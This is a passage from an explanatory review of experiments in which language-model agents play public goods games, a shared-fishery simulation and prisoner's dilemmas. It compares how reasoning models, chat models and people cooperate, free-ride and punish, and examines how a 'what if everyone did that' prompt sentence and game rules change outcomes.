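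The results for punishment are mixed. All five reasoning models punished less when they were the victim and had to give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. As observers, three punished less and two slightly more. DeepSeek and Claude also demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game when they reasoned. Li and Shirado claim in their abstract that reasoning consistently reduces norm enforcement, which is too strong, and they acknowledge the exceptions when they discuss the results.

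In a repeated public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. These figures must exclude the 4,000 points each group received to play with, since a group that always contributes gains another 4,000. With those points included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740, still a large difference but not a fivefold one. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less and the o1 agents slightly more, so both models were responding to the rest of the group.

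Li and Shirado suggest that training on human preferences makes a model's first response generous, while its reasoning methods descend from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They didn't test this possibility. The payoff table provides a simpler explanation for the effect of reasoning, because an agent that compares its own options correctly will find that keeping its points leaves it with more.

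### Free-riding where agents can punish

Comparing payoffs could also lead an agent to support punishment, if it expects punishment to make others contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. They then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away from the recipient.

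An agent counts as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, and the share of humans who joined the sanctioning group is for the final rounds. Models marked with an asterisk had one run, and the others had five.

| | Average contribution | Joined sanctioning group (%) | Free-riders (%) | Punishments per reward |
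|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93 | | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 70 | 30 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43 | 7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 48 | 51 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 69 | 0.60 |

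Every reasoning model contributed less than every model without built-in reasoning, but widespread free-riding occurred mainly in the two o1 models. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed about half its tokens whatever happened. Its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run, but if more reasoning always meant less cooperation, we would expect the average to fall.

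Agents without built-in reasoning also had to justify their decisions, so giving reasons can't by itself explain the difference. The cooperative models cited their own payoff in 84.5 per cent of their justifications for contributing. One Llama agent wrote that maximising the project's earnings would maximise its own payoff "by extension". That is wrong unless other members reward the agent for contributing, because in a group of seven each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions correctly worked out that it would earn the most by contributing nothing. Some of the cooperation among the older chat models may therefore have depended on a mistake that better reasoning corrects.

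Sanctions could also reduce earnings overall. With its average contribution, o3-mini at high effort would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round without sanctions, but it earned only 37, less than the 40 each agent would earn if nobody contributed or punished. Each token spent on punishment removes four tokens from the group in total, while a reward moves a token from one member to another. A model that punishes a lot therefore needs to raise contributions substantially to break even.

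### What if everyone overfished?

The sentence about everyone's behaviour comes from an experiment by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents shared a lake with up to 100 tons of fish and earned $1,000 for each ton they caught. Each month they chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had caught, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the limit of 100 tons. If $h$ tons are in the lake and the group catches $x$, the stock doesn't shrink as long as

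$$2(h-x) \geq h, \quad \text{or} \quad x \leq h/2.$$

A full lake could therefore support a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent. Fishing ended if the stock fell below 5 tons. The simulation lasted at most 12 months, and many models emptied the lake in the first month.

Moral psychologists call it "universalization" when people judge an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added a version of this idea to each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month." The program calculated F and filled it in. In a parallel scenario about pollution, the number in the printed prompt is 10, one agent's share.

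The sentence increased survival by an average of four months, excluding two cases that had already reached the maximum. It also raised each agent's total catch by 29 tons. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per condition instead of the original five, and added newer models. The table shows average survival in months before and after adding the sentence.

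| | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 8 | 2 → 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 → 12 | 2 → 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 → 4.4 | 1 → 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 12 → 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | | 1 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | | 1.3 → 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | | 1 → 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | 12 → 12 |

The reproduction confirms that the sentence can help a lot, but not in every model. The two Llama 2 models gained nothing, and the smallest Qwen gained only a month. Curvo and colleagues write that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did worse with the sentence, but their tables show a large improvement. Size alone doesn't determine the effect, since Llama 3 8B improved greatly and the larger Llama 2 13B did not.

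### A calculation or a moral reason

The sentence combines a question from moral philosophy with the answer to an arithmetic problem. GPT-4o's results suggest that the arithmetic mattered more. Without the sentence, its agents kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months, but each caught only about 71 of a sustainable 120 tons. With it, each agent's total rose to about 117 tons in the original study and 116 in the reproduction. Knowing the safe limit would lead an agent to catch more fish, whereas a moral reason to hold back would not.

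GPT-4o mini provides similar evidence. Without the sentence, its agents emptied the lake in the first month. With it, they averaged exactly 120 tons and never exceeded the limit, so every agent must have caught 10 tons every month. Agents couldn't talk before their first catch, so the number also gave them a common target when many groups failed.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to foresee the long-term effects of overfishing. In a separate test, the models chose a sustainable catch on their own at most 30 per cent of the time, and those that did better also survived longer in the simulation. But difficulty with arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Curvo and colleagues ran a version they consider mathematically equivalent, in which agents had to remove trash from a shared house. Llama 2 7B lasted 11 months and Llama 2 13B lasted all 12, with no sentence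 added to the prompt.

The two games also give a selfish agent different reasons to cooperate. In a single round of the public goods game, contributing always leaves an agent 50 points worse off. In the fishery, if the other four agents catch 10 tons each, the fifth can take the remaining 60 tons and earn $60,000 once, or catch 10 tons a month and earn $120,000 over the year. The prompt tells each agent to optimise its income "in the long run", so the limit helps it do what it was already told to do. The fishery agents also had to think step by step with or without the sentence, so they improved because it added information about the group to their reasoning, not because it made them reason.

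Researchers could test the parts of the sentence separately by giving some agents only the question "What if everybody did that?" and others only the statement that 10 tons per agent is the safe limit. They could also add "If everyone keeps their points, each of you gets 100 instead of 200" to Li and Shirado's game. This addition wouldn't change which option earns a player more, so an increase in contributions would be better evidence that agents contribute for a moral reason. Even then, an agent might contribute because it expects copies of itself to make the same choice.

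### Cooperative framing without a number

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The cooperative prompt described the players as teammates and came close to universalization, though without a calculation, with the line "the more the team puts in together, the better everyone does". The competitive prompt described the others as rivals and instructed agents to maximise their own earnings.

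Neither version significantly changed average contributions compared with a neutral prompt. For the cooperative prompt, this suggests that a general statement about the group's benefit isn't enough to raise contributions, at least in this model family. But the agents had to reply with only a number, so they had little room to reason about the statement. The competitive prompt made small models contribute more and large models less, and these effects offset each other in the average. Half of the conditions used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and this may have weakened the average effect further.

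People's contributions in the comparison experiment fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. In human groups, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but in the Qwen groups it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Three of the six models directed more punishment at high contributors, which gives agents a reason to contribute less. Teo's program also counted replies it couldn't read as no punishment, so some punishments the models chose may not have been applied.

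Teo explains these results with level-k theory, in which players above level 0 make the best reply to the level below, as Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors programs did. On this account, a model retrieves a level that its training associates with a type of game and keeps to it. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally didn't contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt announced that round. It therefore seems to have responded to the type of game without working backwards from the end.

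The idea of a fixed reasoning level fits the public goods game poorly. A selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so every player above level 0 should contribute nothing. But when the prompt stated what the others would give, the largest model reciprocated, giving 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in their average contribution. Many people reciprocate at a similar rate, giving 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more.

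### What newer models do by default

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most newer models defect almost every time in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they have built-in reasoning. This is evidence against the idea, which the early comparisons might suggest, that models cooperate until they reason. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3 30B and the older GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it free-rode in about 80 per cent of cases.

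That is far from the 96 per cent contribution rate that Li and Shirado found for GPT-4o without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points and had GPT-4o reason step by step, so the prompt gave it both a selfish goal and a chance to work out how to achieve it. Qwen3 also reasoned step by step, although the version used has no built-in reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that answered without writing any reasoning. Its defection shows that a capable model can find the selfish option without written reasoning, but doesn't show what it would do without a selfish goal.

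Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The paper's example prompt does not tell models to maximise points. Cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5 per cent with it.

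These defaults also depend on the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's experiment but in 96 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters, while Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner. In Affonso's experiment, the models also played against some programs that always defect, which probably lowered their cooperation. So we can't tell from a single round of one game how generous a model is before it reasons.

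A model's behaviour in the last round shows what kind of payoff reasoning it resembles. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that the model may instead not be working backwards from the end of the game.

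Reasoning about payoffs can also support cooperation when the rules make cooperation profitable. Tewolde and colleagues put average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. Single-round games without added rules scored 0.07. Repeating the game with the same partners, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, raised the score to 0.59. Letting agents hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan raised it to 0.70, and contracts that paid players for particular actions raised it to 0.80. The agents were still trying to maximise their own points and most often gave that as a reason for their choices.

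Reputation helped much less. When agents changed partners each round and saw a new partner's past actions, the score was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish agents can sustain full cooperation with this fuller record. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what happens if everyone ignores reputations would be worth testing, because agents trying to earn more points may be missing a calculation that would lead them to cooperate.
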